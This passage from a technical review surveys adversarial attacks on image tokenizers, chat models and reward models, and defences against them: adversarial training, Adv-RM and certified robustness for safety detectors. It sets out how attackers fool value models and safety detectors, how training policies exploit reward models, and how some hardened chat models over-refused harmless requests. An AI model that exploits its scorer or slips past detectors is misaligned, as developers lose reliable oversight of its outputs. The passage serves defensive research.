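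The image-classifier results therefore predict attacks by pixel editing well, but they are a poor guide to what generators learn in training. Continuous output makes optimising a generator much faster than optimising a text policy, but the two mostly fail in similar ways.

### Pictures converted to tokens

Some newer models convert a picture into tokens before processing it. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that this doesn't give pictures whatever protection text gets from being discrete.

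An image tokenizer uses a neural network to turn the picture into a list of vectors. It then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called the codebook, much as rounding replaces 0.49 with 0. Small changes to the picture often disappear in the rounding. But if a vector lies near the boundary between two entries, a small change can switch the token, just as changing 0.49 to 0.51 switches the rounded value from 0 to 1.

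The attacker never has to choose a token. Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed the pixels, within a limit *e*, to push the vectors as far as possible from their original positions:

maximise Σ |*h*ᵢ(*x* + *d*) − *h*ᵢ(*x*)|², with every pixel change in *d* at most *e*.

Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*-th vector before rounding, so the calculation is smooth and ordinary gradient methods work. The attack needs the weights of the tokenizer's network but not the codebook, the correct label or the much larger model that reads the tokens.

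They also attacked the complete system, including the rounding. The rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, for the same reason as the draw between "tea" and "coffee". Their software therefore rounded as usual when computing the output but ignored the rounding when computing the gradient. This method, called a straight-through estimator, gives only an approximate direction, but the attacker can change the pixels slightly, run the real model and adjust the next step.

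A classifier built on the UniTok tokenizer averaged 84.1% accuracy on three sets of photographs. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most two brightness steps out of 255. For a system built on the TiTok tokenizer, the average across classification and retrieval tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained the tokenizers to give attacked pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals. In the mildest version, UniTok's accuracy under the two-step attack rose to 60.3%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only to 82.4%. Stronger training made UniTok more resistant to larger changes but further lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, to 72.8% in one version.

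A model can therefore represent images as discrete tokens without limiting the attacker to discrete choices. Someone attacking UniTok controls the pixels, which UniTok then converts to tokens, whereas someone typing text can only choose tokens. Janus-Pro is the reverse of UniTok, because it can only choose tokens even though the scorer receives finished pixels, so the scorer's gradient couldn't flow straight into Janus-Pro's weights.

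This matters for value models built on systems that read both text and pictures. Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed a picture's pixels until its tokens resembled those of a different picture, which made a language model write a caption they had chosen. They didn't need access to the language model. An attacker might similarly make a value model score a forbidden picture like an acceptable one, and keeping the value model's weights secret wouldn't help if its tokenizer were public.

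Value models that score images are becoming common. *Arena-T2I Hard* describes HPSv3, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on about a million human preferences. It also describes a scorer that covers video as well as images. Clark and colleagues note that their gradient method could extend to audio, which diffusion models also generate. If a policy passed vectors directly to a value model instead of writing text, the gradient could flow into the policy's weights in the same way. An attacker would also have continuous inputs to adjust if a value model meant for text accepted that text as a screenshot.

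## Whether training on continuous attacks protects text inputs

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, is the standard defence for image classifiers. Write θ for the model's weights, *y* for the right answer and *L* for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. Training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over |*d*| ≤ *e* of *L*(θ, *x* + *d*, *y*) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging perturbation *d* within the limit *e*, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing the weights that perform best against such perturbations.

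With text, the inner maximum would be a search over tokens, which the developer would have to repeat throughout training because an attack found against earlier weights may not work on the current ones. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this takes in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. An earlier method, R2D2, trained a chat model on attacks found with GCG. Each attack took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, and a single update of the weights took 26 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the embeddings instead, which took 10 forward and 10 backward passes per attack and 3.2 seconds per update.

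Tamber and colleagues trained reward models using a single gradient step, which takes even less compute. They shift every token's embedding by a small random amount, take one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the result back inside a ball of radius *e* around the original embeddings. The model then trains on the sum of its ordinary loss and its loss on the shifted input. For a pair of answers, the loss is log(1 + exp(*s*(rejected) − *s*(chosen))). If the scores are 2 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the shift changes them to 1.2 and 0.9, the loss rises to 0.55, and training pushes the two scores apart again.

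### What the ball leaves out

In image experiments, the attacker usually has the same limit on perturbation size that was used in training. A text attacker can use almost none of the perturbations from embedding training, because a perturbed embedding rarely corresponds to a token.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. If two tokens have embeddings of average length and the cosine of the angle between them is *c*, the distance between them is √(2 − 2*c*) times that length. At a cosine of 0.8, the distance is 0.63 times the average length, about six times the larger radius. A neighbour would need a cosine of at least 0.995 to fall inside the ball, so the ball around "bleach" may well contain no other token.

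Enlarging the ball until it reaches other tokens could teach the model to give the same answer to opposite sentences, because a ball large enough to reach "couch" from "sofa" might also reach "never" from "always". In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, a larger radius made models more robust but less useful.

No perturbation radius, however large, covers an inserted sentence, because perturbing a text's embeddings leaves their number unchanged, while inserting a sentence adds new embeddings and shifts the position of every embedding after them.

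The geometry alone doesn't determine whether training on continuous attacks protects text inputs, though. A model may overreact to a token swap for the same reason that it overreacts to a tiny shift in a continuous input. If so, training that fixes one problem could also help with the other.

### Transfer in chat models

Early evidence suggested that training on continuous attacks also protects against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models to refuse harmful requests while an attacker shifted the embeddings, then tested them with text attacks on 40 requests. Robustness generally improved a lot, and one version of a small model, Phi-3-mini, resisted every attack. The same fine-tuning without the embedding attack brought no improvement, so the gains came from including the attack in training.

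They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would have with only four models, so the correlation is weak support for using one attack to predict the other.

Other results from the same work were less encouraging. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request, still often succeeded against two of the models after one version of the training. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, and to accept the same requests phrased politely. For example, the R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely.

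*MIXAT* (2025) tested embedding training against a wider range of attacks and proposed a remedy called MixAT, which first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The ball of allowed perturbations therefore surrounds a real attack instead of the plain request. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, a chat model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if the plain request or any of six attacks produced a harmful answer.

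| What the model trained on | GCG | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Rewritten requests | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Both, separately | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings of rewritten requests (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT plus some GCG attacks | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% |

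Training on embedding attacks stopped most GCG attacks, even though GCG adds tokens and so produces inputs outside any ball around the original. It worked much less well against rewriting, which also produces inputs outside any such ball. Perhaps GCG exploits much the same odd sensitivities as an embedding attack, while a persuasive rewriting works through its meaning.

Most of the gain comes from using both kinds of attack. Placing one on top of the other may add a little more, but the difference between 22.5% and 15% is three of the 40 requests in each test. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT where its table has 15%.) Attacks prepared in advance on the original model gave less protection than attacks generated during training. On Llama-3-8B, the "any attack" rate was 52.5% with prepared attacks and 25% with attacks generated during training.

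Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11 in computing time, or about $80 with GCG attacks added. The greater drawback is that the models became less helpful. On 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Zephyr complied with 98.8% before MixAT training and 74% after. For Llama-3-8B, compliance fell from 98% to 40%.

These results are only indirect evidence about value models. A chat model can resist attacks by refusing all doubtful requests, but a reward model has no equivalent option because it has to rank good answers above bad ones, whatever they look like.

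### A direct test on reward models

Tamber and colleagues compared embedding training with training on real edits, using the 3-billion-parameter reward model they had attacked. For each training answer *x*, they made one edited version *x′* and added a penalty to the loss:

*w* · max(0, *s(x′)* − *s(x)*)².

If *w* is 2 and the edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. An edit that lowers the score incurs no penalty. The edits were random changes to letters and words, single-token swaps ranked by the gradient, or inserted sentences on an unrelated subject.

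Finding a single gradient-ranked swap takes roughly as much compute as a single embedding step. Defenders turned to embeddings because running a long token search for every example takes a lot of compute, and this training avoids that search.

Each cell below gives the attack's success rate and, in brackets, the average number of edits, with a failed attack counted as 512.

| What the model trained on | Random edits | Gradient-ranked swaps | Language-model swaps |
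|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-ranked swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped least. It gave slightly less protection against token swaps than training on inserted sentences, which involves no swaps. It also had no consistent effect against insertions. An unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer in 2.33% of cases without any defence, in 2% to 4% after embedding training (depending on the perturbation radius), and in 0.03% after training on insertions.

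The comparison may be somewhat unfair to embedding training. Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method by how well the model did on unattacked pairs, and even their strongest settings had to beat the untrained model on that measure. This led to a very small radius for embedding training. A larger radius might protect better but reduce accuracy somewhat. The test still shows how much protection each method gives without making the model worse on unattacked pairs, and by that standard swap training is far ahead. Its strongest setting cut the success of gradient-ranked swaps to 42.0%, with an average of 382 edits, while average accuracy on two public tests fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

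No defence stopped swaps suggested by a language model, which still succeeded in 97.0% of cases after combined training. Some of those swaps may have really improved the answer, and a defence shouldn't block improvements.

### Why the number of edits is the better measure

Success rates depend on how long the attacker searches, so a short search can make a defence look stronger than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked their search-engine retriever using two search budgets. With the smaller budget, strong training on random edits cut the success rate of random edits from 72% to 9%. With the full budget, the same training cut it only from 99.7% to 78%.

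Success rates also stop being informative when they are all close to 100%. Combined training barely changed the success rate of the language model's swaps, but it raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83, an increase of about 70%. On the processor assumed earlier, with a 500-token answer, the attack would take about eleven minutes instead of six, which wouldn't deter anyone with a reason to attack.

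The average counts each failed attack as 512 edits, which understates how many edits the hardest answers would take. Among successful attacks, combined training raised the average for gradient-ranked swaps from about 73 edits to 141.

### Policies trained against hardened models

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against the hardened models, because a policy in training doesn't edit a rejected answer word by word. They used an 8-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size, and KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 per nat. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts.

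With the smaller penalty, policies trained on the reward model that had medium-strength combined training won 46.3% of comparisons against policies trained on the ordinary reward model, and lost 42.6%. With the larger penalty, they won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. The average margins were 0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. These differences are small but statistically significant. The policies trained on hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to the starting model.

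Some of the gain could come from ordinary accuracy, because the medium-strength model also scored about a point higher on the public tests. But a version with stronger adversarial training was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary model, and its policies did as well as the medium-strength model's, which is decent evidence that robustness itself helped. The ordinary reward model's policies still clearly beat the untrained policy, so it hadn't failed badly in these runs. This means the experiment tested the defence only under fairly mild optimisation. The judge was also a language model, which could share some of the reward model's weaknesses.

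Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 answers generated by their attack, Adv-RM, with ordinary answers. They labelled the ordinary answer in each pair as better, without asking anyone to judge, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attacking and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the resulting model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional model. In the simulated version of the experiment, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without going wrong. A much simpler method, which uses answers to unrelated prompts as examples of bad answers in the training data, also performed quite well.

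The whole Adv-RM procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. This amount of compute is manageable because Adv-RM trains one attacking policy per round and reuses its output, whereas R2D2 had to keep updating a separate attack for each example.

Adding many more than 1,000 attack answers made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the answers were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. This lack of variety is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that the attack stopped working. Nguyen and colleagues' photograph classifier also learned to reject one generator's pictures, but that was little evidence that it would resist other searches. Nobody has reported running a long token search, or TOMPA, against a reward model hardened with Adv-RM. The longer stable training is better evidence of robustness, because those policies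 were free to find any exploit within their reach.

### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

Discrete text gives a defender one advantage. If the attacker may use only a finite list of edits, the defender can sometimes check every case. The sentence about lunch in a cafe had 1,296 versions under its list of synonyms. If a value model gives all of them the same verdict, no attack restricted to that list can change the verdict. This proof is called a certificate, and a model that has one is certifiably robust to those word substitutions.

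Longer texts have too many versions to check one by one, so the defender needs a bound that covers them all. Randomised smoothing provides one by replacing the model's single output with an average of its outputs on many copies of the text, each with a random selection of tokens hidden.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, worked out what this guarantees for safety detectors, models that judge whether a request is harmful. Let *g(x)* be the average verdict, between 0 and 1, when each token is hidden with probability *q*. If an attacker substitutes *k* tokens to make *x′*, then

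*g(x′)* ≥ *g(x)* − (1 − *q*^*k*).

The random masks cover all *k* changed tokens with probability *q*^*k*. When they do, the detector receives the same text it would have received without the attack. The attacker can influence the detector's output only on the other copies, and the formula assumes the worst possible output for all of those.

Suppose the average verdict is 0.95 and the detector raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

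| Share of tokens hidden | Substitutions that cannot prevent the alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 59 |

The larger guarantees are hard to obtain in practice. With 99% of the tokens hidden, a detector receives only about one token of a 100-token request, so it is unlikely to average 0.95 on any input.

For the same average verdict, replacing tokens with random ones gives at least as large a guarantee as hiding them. Chen and colleagues certified a detector built on GPT-4o this way against an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in a harmful request. When the attacker could change only tokens appended to the request, they certified a detector built on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41. They also proved that any larger guarantee would require information about the model beyond the average verdict.

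A similar method for pictures adds random noise to the pixels and averages the verdicts, which gives a guarantee against any perturbation below a certain total size. But substituting a word in a text may change the right answer. If a defender certifies a value model's verdict on "He took her bike with permission" against one substitution, the model must give the same verdict when "without" replaces "with", so the certificate proves that the model is wrong about one of the two sentences. Earlier researchers developed certificates that cover only substitutions from lists of synonyms, which avoid this problem if the lists are good.

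The guarantees also cover far fewer edits than real attacks use. Successful language-model swaps against Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward model needed about 70 edits, more than ten times the larger average that Chen and colleagues certified.

Such a certificate gives almost no protection against unconstrained search, because it covers only the neighbourhood of a text chosen in advance. Even the 80 trillion double swaps of a 100-token text are a negligible share of the roughly 10^511 texts of that length, and unconstrained search does not keep a policy in training among them. If the policy's answer differed from a certified text in all 100 tokens, *q*^*k* would be about 0.00003 even with 90% of tokens hidden, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

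A developer could train a policy directly against the smoothed model, but that model is still a learned scorer and will overrate some answers. If the policy finds a bad answer with an average verdict of 0.95 for "acceptable", the formula guarantees that every text within five substitutions of that answer will also pass.
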